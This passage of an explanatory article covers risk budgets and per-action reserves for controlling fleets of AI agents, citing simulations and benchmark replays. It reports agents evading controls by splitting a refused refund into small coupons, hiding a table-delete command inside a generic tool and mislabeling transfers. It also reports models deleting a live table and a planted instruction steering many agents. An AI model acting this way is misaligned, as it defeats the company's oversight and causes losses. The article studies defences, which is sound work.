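Raising the budget recovers some of this upside but causes more overruns. When the budget was twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Letting a person approve exceptions is a better option. In another simulation, a reviewer who could approve 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the purchases proposed after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company would at least know it had accepted.

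The company can also set aside part of the budget for particular tasks. When one group of agents misbehaved and used up a shared budget, another group could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting each group to 60% of the budget raised the second group's completion rate to 89%. Without such a limit, an attacker who couldn't steal the money could still stop the honest agents from working by using up the budget.

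### A reserve for each action

Chen's method prices each action against a safe default. It first sorts actions into seven classes, each with its own default. If the reserve can't cover an action, the software uses the default for that class instead.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | Go ahead |
| Add information | Save an internal note | Go ahead |
| Change information | Edit an address | Record the proposed change without making it |
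| Destroy information | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set amount | Go ahead |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above that amount | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Book a flight | Refer it to a person |

Actions in three of the classes use none of the reserve because their safe default is the action itself. For the other four, the software estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default, adds a safety margin and deducts the total from the reserve.

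The designer chooses α, the acceptable chance that losses will ever exceed the amounts deducted to cover them, and divides it among the actions:

P(total loss ever exceeds total deductions) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T = α

With α at 5% and 100 actions, each deduction must cover that action's loss with 99.95% probability, given everything that has happened so far. The guarantee holds even if the losses are related, but the deductions have to be large. The software doesn't return the unused part when an action goes well, so even an agent that never makes a mistake will eventually run out of budget. In *Conservative Bandits*, by contrast, good results added to the reserve.

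The 22-fold range mentioned earlier, in the reserve needed to grant half of the requested authority, comes from these four settings:

| Setting | Type of evidence | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulation of five cases | 289 |
| Online retail | Replay of 30 recorded benchmark runs | 576 |
| Airline bookings | Replay of 30 recorded benchmark runs | 1,014 |
| Database changes | Replay of 360 recorded runs by three language models | 6,457 |

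The reserve was larger where the most serious actions were harder to undo. Deleting a database table required a reserve of about 6,400 units on its own. But these figures also depend on the losses Chen assigned to each mistake, so a real airline might need far more or far less than a real database company.

In the refund simulation, pricing worked better than a fixed cap on each action. The fixed cap granted about 75% of the requested authority, with an average loss of $287. With a reserve of 700 units, pricing granted 77% and cut the average loss to $147. The simulation also penalized refusals of legitimate refunds, so the method couldn't score well just by blocking everything.

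The database results show a weakness. With a reserve of 6,250 units, no run deleted a table. With 6,500 units, 53% of runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. A reserve large enough to allow a deletion also allows a mistaken one, because the amount required for a deletion reflects the possible damage, not whether the agent has a good reason.

Chen also ran a small live test in which three models proposed actions while working on a real database. With a reserve of 500 units, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500, two of the models deleted a table that was still in use, each in all five of its runs, and the third did so in two of five. The deletion carried an assigned loss of $1,350, but the software required about 6,360 units to allow it. That wide safety margin would also block many useful deletions.

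Agents can exploit the boundaries between classes. In one stress test, the software refused a $500 refund that needed 675 units because the reserve held only 500. It then allowed ten $50 coupons, each small enough to be free, and the customer received the same $500. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments E to one customer over a period and charging

1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

The ten coupons then count as 675 units too. The software also has to approve the whole set before issuing the first coupon, or it could pay out some of the money before the reserve ran out. In another test, an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database tool. The software counted this as 230 units instead of 1,000 until it examined the command itself.

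The reserve in these experiments covered one run at a time. If a company gave each of its 50 agents a separate reserve, the fleet as a whole could still overspend, so the agents would need to share one reserve.

### Wrong prices and losses that arrive together

A budget of this kind limits the sum of the prices, so actual losses can exceed it if the prices are too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the prices in the purchasing simulation, which has the same effect as doubling the budget, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. The halved price was 26% of a purchase, just above the average loss of 25%, so a fully used budget left almost no room for above-average losses.

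When they multiplied the prices by four, the fleet made only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. They prefer this error because a company can see that the software is refusing too much and correct it. However, the company can't see what the refused purchases would have earned. High prices are therefore sensible at first, as long as somebody regularly reviews a sample of refusals.

The budget also depends on identifying each action's type correctly. When actions were labeled correctly, a budget based on residual loss let agents do 1.8 times as much work by value as one based on the full purchase price. But when attacker-controlled agents labeled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The software should therefore determine the type from the tool and the request, and deduct the highest amount that might apply for any action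 it can't identify.

The software's method of calculating prices can also make them too low. It uses value-at-risk at 95% confidence, which overlooks rare losses, as the insurance rule does. An action with a 4% chance of losing $20,000 would have a price of zero, so the software would allow any number of them. Fifty such actions would have an 87% chance of causing at least one loss if they were independent, and a 4% chance of losing $1 million if they all failed together.

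Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this. Each action would then use 0.04 × $20,000 / 0.05 = $16,000 of the budget, so a $250,000 budget would cover 15 of them. If all 15 failed together they would lose $300,000, but the chance of that is 4%, within the 5% that the company has accepted. Adding up expected shortfalls never understates the expected shortfall of the total, however closely the losses are related. But when the losses are independent, the software will refuse too many actions.

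Even expected shortfall fails if the event that makes everyone act also changes how much each action can lose. When many buyers try to cancel orders at once, suppliers may refund less. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this by reducing the average recovery during the rush from 75% to 25%. A $15,000 purchase then lost $11,250 on average, but the software still charged only $7,800 against the budget. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the fleet was within its budget according to the accounts.

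Raising the prices during the rush helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps, detection made no difference. At about 2.5 proposals a step, the agents would use up the room the budget had left for the rush in about seven steps, so the prices would have to rise before then.

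There is some evidence from real models that agents do act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. The task largely determined which outside actions an agent took, so different agents facing the same situation tended to do the same thing. When testers hid one malicious instruction in a shared resource, an average of 84% of the runs that shared the resource took the same outside action, even though their tasks differed. The evidence comes from benchmark tests rather than company fleets, but it supports the worry that one message could trigger many agents at once.

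*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains why the worst losses may be especially likely to coincide. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity. A single attack can make an agent more likely to do harm, extend what it can reach and make recovery harder. In their simulation, attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. These numbers illustrate how this could happen and are not estimates of how often it will.

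Using several AI models instead of one can reduce the chance that every agent has the same fault. But Nagaraj and Lee warn that agents running on different models can still all make the same mistake if they copy one another more when they are under stress.

### Harms without a common unit

Losses from purchases, refunds and share trades are measured in dollars. An agent can also expose private data or break the law, and both methods must convert these harms into a common unit to count them against a single budget. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate exists, and that choosing one only hides a value judgement in a number.

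The choice of rate can decide what an agent may do. Suppose an action could expose 1,000 customer records and the company has $250,000 left in its budget. At $100 a record, the action costs $100,000 and goes ahead, but at $300 a record it costs $300,000 and the software refuses it. The person who set the rate may not have had this case in mind.

Nagaraj and Lee also object that a reserve works only for losses that money can repair. A bank can use its capital to cover a bad loan, but no reserve can make leaked data secret again. Although economists estimate the value of irreversible choices, such as whether to develop a wilderness, those estimates help people decide and cannot restore what is lost.

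They also prove that, under their assumptions, spending more on detecting and reversing mistakes can never bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit. One assumption is that a review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A check that refuses actions before they take effect is designed to intercept them, so the proof is a strong argument against paying for the damage afterwards but a weaker one against budgets that can block actions in time. The proof still applies to harmful actions that such a budget prices low enough to allow.

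A company could keep separate budgets, allowing its fleet $250,000 of financial loss and 200 exposed records a day, and require every action to fit within both. It would then refuse the action that might expose 1,000 records, whatever that action was worth in dollars. The company would still have to decide how many exposed records to accept, but its customers and regulators could see that number and dispute it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate budgets but did not test them.

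Each extra budget can block more good actions. If five budgets each blocked 10% of good actions, independently of one another, the fleet would lose about 41% of them. Separate budgets therefore make most sense for the few kinds of harm that a company would never knowingly trade for money.

Some of those budgets should be zero. If a company never wants an agent to delete the only copy of its customers' data, it shouldn't rely on setting a high price for the deletion, because a large enough reserve could cover it. The surest approach is to give the agents no tool that can delete the data. A person can still delete it when there is a good reason, which is little burden unless the need comes up often.
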